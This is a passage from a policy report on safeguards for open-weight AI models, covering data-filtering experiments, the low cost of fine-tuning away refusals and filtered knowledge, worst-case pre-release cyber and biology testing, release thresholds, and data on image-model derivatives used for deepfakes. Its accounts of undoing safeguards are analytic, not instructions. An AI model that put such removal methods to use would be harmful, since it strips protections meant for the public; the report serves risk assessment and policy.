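If that is right, filtering protects best where good teaching material is rare. Reliable texts on altering a dangerous virus are rare and hard for a beginner to judge, whereas sexual images and fraudulent emails are plentiful and easy to recognise. The most encouraging results on filtering therefore come from a subject where attackers face an unusually hard task, and we should expect less from filtering against most of the harms in this report.

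Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker has the material that was filtered out. They trained models to predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering worked, and worked better in larger models. The researchers then trained the models further on the missing proteins. Full recovery cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. The two smallest models had already regained the ability to predict viral sequences at the first check.

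The number of steps or tokens also depends on what counts as recovery. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with about 1 billion weights. Further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles brought the model level with an unfiltered one. That is about one three-thousandth of what the Deep Ignorance models resisted. However, Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted the text of medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues asked exam questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and habits of medical writing long before it knows much medicine. The subjects, models and filters also differed, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

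To improve on filtering, Glarou and Jaggi added one step in reverse after every fifty steps of the main training, making the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. In a model with 1 billion weights, this raised the amount of text needed for recovery about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens. In a model a tenth of that size, the increase was only threefold, which suggests that the method may work better still on larger models. The side effects were small. But 2.1 million tokens is less than 1% of the text used in the Deep Ignorance attack, so the method has not yet been shown to make recovery difficult.

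### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which also tested what a capable attacker could turn the model into, describes two changes OpenAI made to the training data. The company removed harmful material, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

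To test the second measure, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so refusals would not distort the scores. If cutting the data had worked, gpt-oss should have scored lower on biology, but the two models scored about the same.

If a dataset is halved, a fact that appeared in forty documents will still appear in about twenty, and the model may well learn it from those. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. Their comparison was also better controlled, because they trained the same model with and without filtering. gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in other ways, which could have hidden a modest effect.

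Wallace and colleagues infer from the same result that adding biology data back might not make gpt-oss much more dangerous, since halving the biology data made so little difference. That is possible, but it would mean that the model already contained most of the information it could gain from the data.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Thorough filtering can keep a subject out of a model, while light filtering may have no measurable effect. A developer can truthfully say in either case that it has filtered its training data, so the public cannot tell from that statement how thorough the filtering was. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none specified what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

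### Knowledge, attitudes and skills

Filtering training data has worked much less well at preventing toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests than at removing scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic or other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these projects, the filtered versions did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

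They suggest that the explanation is how much information a model needs. A laboratory procedure is precise, and only a small share of documents describe it, so a model trained without those documents cannot work out the details. Insulting someone takes no special information. The words are common in ordinary text, so a model trained without abusive messages can still write one. Such a model may also be worse at recognising abuse, and so worse at learning to refuse.

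A result from Rathi and Radford fits this account. They tried to teach their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model can't recognize toxicity this way, because the words are familiar and only the way people use them is harmful.

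Preventing a model from helping with fraud is more like preventing toxicity than like removing knowledge of virology, because a developer cannot remove the ability to write a plausible business email without ruining the model for office work.

Hacking requires both specialised knowledge and ordinary programming skill. The best evidence about it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 4 November. Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at attacking software as it was trained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later phase, in which the model practises tasks and the training software reinforces what succeeds. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

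It then tested the released model against a version trained without these removals. In each task the model receives the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, together with a short hint, and has to write an exploit, meaning an attack that uses the flaw to run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

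| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version with that data had improved on K3 by 57 percentage points, and the released model still improved on it by 48, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase. Most of the improvement apparently came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot was advertising and wanted to keep.

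According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wants to avoid publishing weights that push the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own figures, the removal may have lowered K3.1 Pro's score for writing exploits from above that of DeepSeek's rival open-weight model to below it. That is a meaningful reduction in marginal risk, though it does little to help people whose software is among the 81%.

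Moonshot has not published the test or released the version trained with the security material left in, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison even with the released weights. The experiment also differs from *Deep Ignorance* because Moonshot did not start from an untrained model. In its announcement on the Kimi site, the company describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training. Moonshot removed security material from the added training, but K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The published scores also don't show how much further training it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

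### Image generators

Image generators can combine things that appear only separately in their training data, so Stability AI and other companies have promised to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in that data.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested a strict version of this idea. Concept filtering means removing every picture that shows a certain thing, in this case a child, from the training data so that the model can't combine it with sexual content. The researchers filtered out children rather than sexual content because "a person under 18" is easier to define.

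The first obstacle was finding the images of children. The researchers tried more than twenty automatic methods, and the best detected 94%. Popular training collections contain billions of images, so the 6% it missed could amount to millions.

They then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter. For legal and ethical reasons, they could not test whether the models produced abuse images, so they asked for a child wearing glasses, which is harmless but also combines two concepts. Human raters judged the results. The filter made such pictures harder to get, and the children in them looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. But a user was still very likely to get one within 12 attempts.

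Counting attempts is a sensible measure, because a person who gets a useless picture can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A filter that cuts the success rate from one half to one quarter therefore raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success only from 5 to 11. At a few seconds per picture, the extra attempts take less than a minute.

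Someone who holds the weights can also train the model further. When the researchers trained the filtered models on pictures of children, the number of attempts needed fell back to roughly the level of the unfiltered models. They could reintroduce the missing concept even when the filter had been perfect. They concluded that current filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

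They propose that an open-weight model is secure if changing it to produce the forbidden content takes about as much effort as training a new model. The filter fell far short of this standard, which is close to what this report calls prevention. Filtering also made the models less useful to ordinary users, because they were worse at drawing playgrounds and at showing young women when asked for a woman or a mother.

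A child wearing glasses is an imperfect stand-in for a sexual image of a child. Glasses are common in training pictures, whereas a developer could also remove sexual images, which would leave the model with less to combine. But that filter can fail too. Creţu and colleagues note that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed the pictures that an automatic scorer rated most sexual, and others later showed that the model could still produce explicit images.

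In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tried to stop attackers from easily reteaching an unwanted concept to an existing image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, while still letting other people adapt the model to their own purposes. They alternated between two kinds of training. The first made the model worse at the concept and pushed its internal processing of that concept towards random noise. The second used harmless pictures to keep the model useful.

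The results were good by the standards of the field. After 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images, the last point shown, the model protected with GIFT still produced noise or failed pictures. An older method that erases a concept let explicit content return quickly. Another blocked it but left the model bad at learning anything else. GIFT was less durable against the imitation of painters. It blocked Van Gogh's style completely only until about step 600. After that, the model began to copy the pictures used in the attack, though it still could not apply the style properly to a new subject.

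The attack on the sexual-content safeguard used only 20 explicit images, from the same collection as the 20 used to build the defence. The researchers protected the model against one concept at a time, while a real developer would need to block many. They also say that the method does not guarantee immunity and that better attacks may defeat it. Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but that outside testers have generally needed no more than several hundred steps to defeat such defences. We would therefore learn more from an independent attack on GIFT than from a longer one by its inventors.

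### From steps to harm

The researchers chose the attacks in all these experiments, so their results show the minimum an attacker could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues say this about their own work. A different kind of further training might have broken their models' safeguards sooner, and an attacker needs to find only one method that works.

The researchers also measured substitutes for harm, using exam questions in place of weapons, medical articles in place of dangerous texts, and glasses in place of abuse. These substitutes are reasonable, and often the only lawful choice. But a model that fails a virology exam may still help someone with another part of making a weapon, and someone without a laboratory may get no use from a model that passes. The language models in the controlled filtering experiments were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about four hundred times as many weights as the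 models of O'Brien and colleagues, who trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half of the exam questions correctly.

None of the experiments included people who might misuse a model, so they don't show how many of them would give up if removing a safeguard took $50 and an evening's work. That might stop nearly everyone who is merely curious but not the people likely to cause harm. Only the person who modifies the model has to do this, and others may just need to find the modified version. If 10,000 people download a version that one person spent $50 to make, the cost is half a cent per user. If nobody publishes one, each person has to find the data, rent a processor and learn how to use it.

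## Testing before release and the decision to release

An attacker may need only $50 and an evening to undo a safeguard in an open-weight model, but they need the weights first. Barring theft, the developer fully controls whether and when to release them. It has no other control this complete, and it loses this one at release because it can't take the weights back.

A developer can therefore keep a promise not to publish the weights of any model whose tests show more than a stated level of risk. This is a conduct promise, and keeping it does not depend on the good behaviour of users or hosting platforms. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) mentions a precedent among closed models, in which Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking ability. The protection such a promise gives depends on what the tests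 can detect and where the developer sets the limit.

### What an ordinary test misses

Developers usually test the version of a model they are about to release. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. But a model may score low on a dangerous task only because it refused, and people who download the model can remove the refusals.

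One of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss shows how much modifying a model can change its score. The test requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI modified the model as an attacker might, it scored higher than the experts.

An ordinary test gives only a lower bound on the risk, because people can get at least as much out of the weights as the testers did, and possibly far more. In a worst-case test, the testers modify the model as a capable adversary would and then measure what it can do. Tse and colleagues consider this necessary before any open-weight release, because it gives a better estimate of the most that somebody could extract.

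A test result is still an estimate, since a real attacker may have better methods than the testers. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A promise not to release models found to be dangerous is therefore much easier to keep than a promise to release only safe models.

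### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could modify the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, until it reached the level the company calls High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues left out a third category that OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to High.

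OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused harmful requests, and made them more capable in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

The researchers mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the modified gpt-oss could do no more than o3, it would presumably be below High too. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

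The strengthened model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss without web access.

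The modifications did little to improve gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, difficulty using tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

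Attackers can also try again after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk discovery.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's High threshold. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to release it. This is how a promise of this kind should work, because OpenAI defined the limit first and released the weights only after testing a modified model against it.

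The test could have understated or overstated the risk. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous. They also compared their modified version of gpt-oss with unmodified open-weight competitors, which probably made it look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI consulted outsiders, but it chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision.

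### Two governments test Kimi K3

Governments can also test a model before its weights are public if the developer first offers it as a hosted service. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By contrast, CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after its developer, Z.AI, published the weights.

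The agencies first had K3 try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. This test, ExploitBench, gives credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

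The second test was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

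That conclusion needs some caution. The simulated network had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attack. K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the agencies could run.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so refusals probably had little effect on the measured results. However, the agencies do not report trying to strengthen K3 the way OpenAI strengthened gpt-oss, so their results are a lower bound on its ability. They made no recommendation about the release, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights. The assessment gave defenders and the public some warning, but Moonshot alone decided whether to release the model.

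### What two weeks could change for GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August 2026. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in controlled settings. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August.

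This is an example of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote its open-weight framework with Z.AI, so Wagner had a connection to the company through his employer.

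The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores for hacking ability:

| Model | CyberGym (finding known flaws) | ExploitBench (building attacks) | ExploitGym (tasks solved within six hours, of 869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

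The ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with the two governments' scores. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but was still well behind them at building attacks.

The card lists the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores that Z.AI announced at launch. The company may have copied the earlier figures, but nothing in the card suggests that the two weeks made the model less capable of hacking. The card also reports no safety test results, so outsiders cannot tell from it what the extra testing found.

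Z.AI had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these measures, only the refusal training comes with the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI describes such training as often easy to reverse. Z.AI acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

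The delay could have helped defenders more. Z.AI said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and every flaw repaired before 28 August was one fewer for attackers to use. But two weeks is a short time to repair thousands of flaws and get the updates to everyone who runs the software. AISI estimated that earlier open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, and described this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Two more weeks would lengthen that time by roughly a tenth.

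A delay can also give the developer time to change its mind. But on launch day Z.AI said it planned to publish the weights within two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, write that the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not mention any result that would have led the company to withhold the weights.

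According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Anthropic published a report in October arguing that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in this dispute. But even if Z.AI had agreed with the report, it could no longer have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. One copy of the model card shows 410,074 downloads in one month.

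### Release thresholds and who sets them

The framework that Z.AI and Concordia AI published in November sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Release the weights, document the model and watch for harmful effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users or a hosted service |
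| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Developers place a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what those people could extract from the weights, and how well society could cope with the results. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh all four together instead of testing each separately. They also say an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot rely on monitoring or account bans.

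The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights, because most of the measures that make its risks tolerable stop working once the weights are public. A staged release therefore makes sense only if, before the last stage, tests show that the risk is lower than the developer feared or defenders become better prepared. Otherwise, the last stage exposes the public to the same risk that the developer considered too high at the start.

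*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a series of steps from a hosted service for a few users, through monitored public access, to open weights, and says that a model need not reach the last step. In a possible intermediate step, customers can train their own versions on the company's machines, where the company can still monitor them and revoke access.

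Before releasing its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also tested versions of both models that it had modified to comply with harmful requests. These versions were comparable to existing open-weight models on tasks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, but acknowledged that it had not yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next step or what should stop it. Until it settles this, outsiders cannot check its decisions against criteria set in advance.

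Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on outcomes, and defines catastrophic ones in cybersecurity, in chemistry and biology, and in loss of control over AI. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the framework as a more rigorous version of the company's earlier policy. In the same week of April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release open versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to make sure that they did not add new levels of safety risk.

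All these companies set their own limits, so they can choose a high one, interpret it generously or revise it when a promising model exceeds it. Zhang notes that such policies are largely untested and that nobody knows whether companies would follow them under pressure. The releases of gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 don't settle this, because OpenAI found that its model was below the limit and Z.AI delayed its release by only two weeks. It would be a much harder test if a company had finished an expensive model that exceeded its limit and competitors were close behind.

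Developers can weaken this objection by committing themselves before they see the results. Zhang proposes that they specify in advance which attackers worry them, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before running it. The description would cover the attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's imagined attacker with millions of dollars to spend is a partial example. If a developer fixes both the attacker and the limit beforehand and lets outsiders run some of the tests, it has much less room to adjust the standard to suit the model.

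The thresholds also leave out most of the harms in this report. Meta's and OpenAI's cover cyberattacks but not ordinary fraud or sexual deepfakes. Tse and colleagues do include large-scale manipulation among their red lines. Thinking Machines tested for a wider range of harmful content, but it describes worst-case results only for cyberattacks and weapons.

A developer could also set a limit for the other harms. It could promise, for instance, not to publish an image generator that produces sexual images of real people after a modest amount of further training. Judging by the experiments on image filters, many useful image generators would fail that test, which may be why developers have been slow to adopt such a limit.

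### If a rival releases anyway

A developer that holds back a model may achieve little if a competitor soon publishes something similar. Keeping the promise then prevents less harm, though it is no harder to keep except for the added commercial pressure. OpenAI and Thinking Machines used a version of this argument when they pointed out that comparable open-weight models already existed.

Withholding a model prevents more harm the further it is ahead of its rivals, and little if it only matches them. Z.AI was ahead in August 2026, since GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. Another developer would probably have caught up eventually, but withholding the weights until then would have given defenders more time.

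Comparisons with rivals can also hide how small increases add up over successive releases. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July and GLM-5.3 scored 54% in August. Moonshot could report an increase of 8 points over GLM-5.2, and Z.AI could then report an increase of 22 points over Kimi K3, but the total increase in two months was 30 points. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider the absolute risk of a release as well as the marginal risk. A fixed limit has the advantage of not rising each time a competitor publishes a stronger model.

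Withholding a model also hurts defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards on American closed models blocked its requests for help. A limited release to vetted defenders would preserve part of this benefit, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and small organisations may struggle to get access in an emergency.

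### If attackers improve after the test

A developer tests a model over a few weeks, but attackers can work on the published weights for years. They may find better ways to modify the model, connect it to better tools or collect data the testers lacked. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change in training, tools or the form of release. Once the weights are public, however, a worse result can only serve as a warning, and other people have to deal with the consequences if the model turns out to belong in the red zone.

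GLM-5.3 shows how much a published model can improve. According to its model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Z.AI released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June and launched GLM-5.3 within two months. The new version scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench and solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. Few attackers could have done the same, because Z.AI knew the model better than any outsider and had the resources of a major developer. But a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate this improvement to show accurately what the weights made possible. By contrast, OpenAI's attempt to strengthen gpt-oss in cybersecurity had barely changed its scores.

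The best protection against such surprises is a wide margin between the test result and the limit. OpenAI's margin in biology may have been narrow. The modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and by the release OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

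## What happened with image and video generators

Tests before release can only estimate what people will do with a model. Open-weight image generators have been in public use since 2022, and researchers can search some of the sites that host their derivatives, so there is also a record of what people have done with them. Stability AI's releases provide something close to an experiment, because the company released one model trained on poorly filtered data and another trained on strictly filtered data, then apparently returned to its earlier practice.

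### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

After a beta test, Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and the removable filter described earlier. It had updated the model several times by October. Kamachee and colleagues consider none of these measures a substantial barrier to misuse. Stability AI could not enforce its terms against people who ran their own copies, and it did not report testing the model for sexual deepfakes. The training data came from LAION-5B and included a lot of pornography.

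At first, people who misused the model for sexual deepfakes mostly made pictures of celebrities. Within months, other developers had published software that could adapt the model to depict a particular person, using only a few photographs. After that, anyone with pictures on social media or in a school yearbook could become a target.

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training data. Many users were angry. According to The Decoder, Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, replied that users could train the model further on adult content if they wanted it, and that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model containing both adult content and images of children. His first reply was a concession that the filter made adult content harder to generate but did not prevent it.

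Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes in version 2.1. The technical report for the next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023, gave no details about adult content in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had gone back to including it after the complaints.

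They counted the derivatives of each generation on Civitai, the most popular platform for derivatives that specialise in adult content. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Generation | Derivatives tagged as adult | Adult derivatives for each other derivative | Other derivatives (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
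| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Searches for explicit pictures gave a similar result. They returned at least 179,345 hits for the first generation and 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for the second generation. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and less use for adult content, but acknowledge that changes in model design and user preferences may have contributed.

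### How much of the difference the filter explains

Between the first and second generations, the number of adult derivatives fell by 99.5%. But people hardly used version 2 as a basis for anything, and the number of other derivatives, shown in the last column of the table, also fell by about 99%.

If version 2 had had the same ratio of adult to other derivatives as version 1, it would have had about 460 adult derivatives. It had 186, about 60% fewer than expected from its general unpopularity alone. That difference is substantial, but much smaller than the fall from 37,075 to 186 suggests.

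The filter may also have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce adult content. If many of the most active hobbyists left for that reason, others may have followed.

But users had other reasons to stay away. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* that version 2 had a new text encoder, the component that interprets a user's request. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, this forced people to relearn how to write their requests. Artnet News reported that the model also no longer produced photorealistic celebrities or imitated certain artists. Losing realistic images of celebrities would have made some deepfakes harder to create, but it also put off people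 who wanted harmless pictures of film stars.

SDXL's numbers add less to the comparison than they appear to, because outsiders do not know what the model's training data contained. One reason to think that Stability AI had stopped filtering strictly is that people made so much adult content with SDXL, so that content cannot also be independent evidence of what happens when a company stops filtering.

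The figures for the second generation also combine versions 2.0 and 2.1, which had different filters. Adult derivatives stayed rare after Stability AI loosened the filter, perhaps because the looser filter was still strict enough, or because the people who wanted adult content had already given up on version 2.

### What people used instead

Even if the filter caused the whole difference, the table would not show that it reduced abuse, because version 1 was still available to anyone who wanted sexual images. If everyone who would have abused version 2 abused version 1 instead, the filter would have prevented no abuse, and the counts for version 2 would be the same as those in the table.

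Many people kept using version 1 after version 2 came out. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) reported in *Deepfakes on Demand* that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years after version 2's release, though most of those downloads may have been for innocent purposes.

The availability of version 1 also makes it harder to judge how strong the filter was. As Mostaque said, users could train version 2 on adult content. Few published models trained this way, but users had little reason to make them when version 1 already did what they wanted. Without version 1, more people would probably have retrained version 2, and it might have had thousands of adult derivatives instead of 186.

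A filter on version 1 would therefore have been more effective than the same filter three months later, because in August 2022 there was no comparable unfiltered model to download. A strict filter on SDXL could also have helped by keeping that model's better image quality from people who were unwilling to retrain it. Stability AI removed adult content only from version 2, the generation that people could most easily do without.

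### Derivatives that depict real people

Kamachee and colleagues used adult content as a stand-in for abusive images, although most adult content is not abuse. Searching for abusive images would have raised legal and ethical problems, and people mostly make and share them out of sight. The researchers assume that if people often use a model for adult content, they also often use it for sexual deepfakes. They acknowledge that some adult derivatives produce only cartoons.

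Hawkins and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm itself by counting derivatives made to depict identifiable people. They collected every model on Civitai that its creator had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They then hand-labelled 15,349 derivatives, on both Civitai and Hugging Face, of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of open-weight image models from Black Forest Labs. They also examined the platforms' rules and how easily people could make derivatives depicting an identifiable person. They did not generate any images.

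The first part found 34,439 derivatives, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women, one a man and two groups. "Celebrity" was a loose description, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Only 2,804 users had uploaded all these derivatives, and one of them had uploaded 975. On average, each uploader's derivatives were downloaded more than 5,000 times. We cannot tell from this how many people downloaded them, because one person may download many derivatives. Still, the figures support the third premise of the argument from lost control, that a few people with the necessary skill can supply everyone else.

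For the second part, the researchers left out derivatives that people scarcely used, and judged the rest by their names and descriptions:

| Model family | Derivatives examined | Openly sexual | Depicting a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 4.8% | 29.2% |

About 96% of the derivatives that depicted a real person depicted a woman. Few of them had openly sexual names, but the names are weak evidence of their purpose, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people and uploaders therefore had a reason to be discreet. Many uploaders described their derivatives in suggestive terms. A derivative that produces a convincing likeness can also be used to make a birthday card or a political hoax.

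These figures cast some doubt on using adult content to measure deepfakes. Flux and Stable Diffusion look similar when judged by openly sexual derivatives, but people adapted Flux to depict real individuals four times as often. The low number of adult derivatives of Stable Diffusion 2 may also be a poor guide to how many deepfakes people made with it.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) found a similar gap on Civitai. Their study, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 public requests from October 2023 to January 2025, in which users offered the site's virtual currency to anyone who would make what they wanted. Most requests were for derivatives. By the platform's own ratings, 43% of all requests included adult example pictures. The researchers confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes, mostly of famous women, but only 24 of these included adult pictures.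 The true overlap was probably larger, because requesters knew the rules and the researchers could check the adult requests only by their text. Someone without the skill or time to make a derivative could get one this way, since requesters paid for a submission in 84% of all requests.

Flux also provides evidence that a new model can add to the harm even when unsafe ones are already in circulation. When Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024, people had already been making sexual deepfakes with Stable Diffusion for two years. Yet Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of derivatives depicting celebrities jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Flux produced better pictures than earlier open-weight models, and people could adapt it cheaply.

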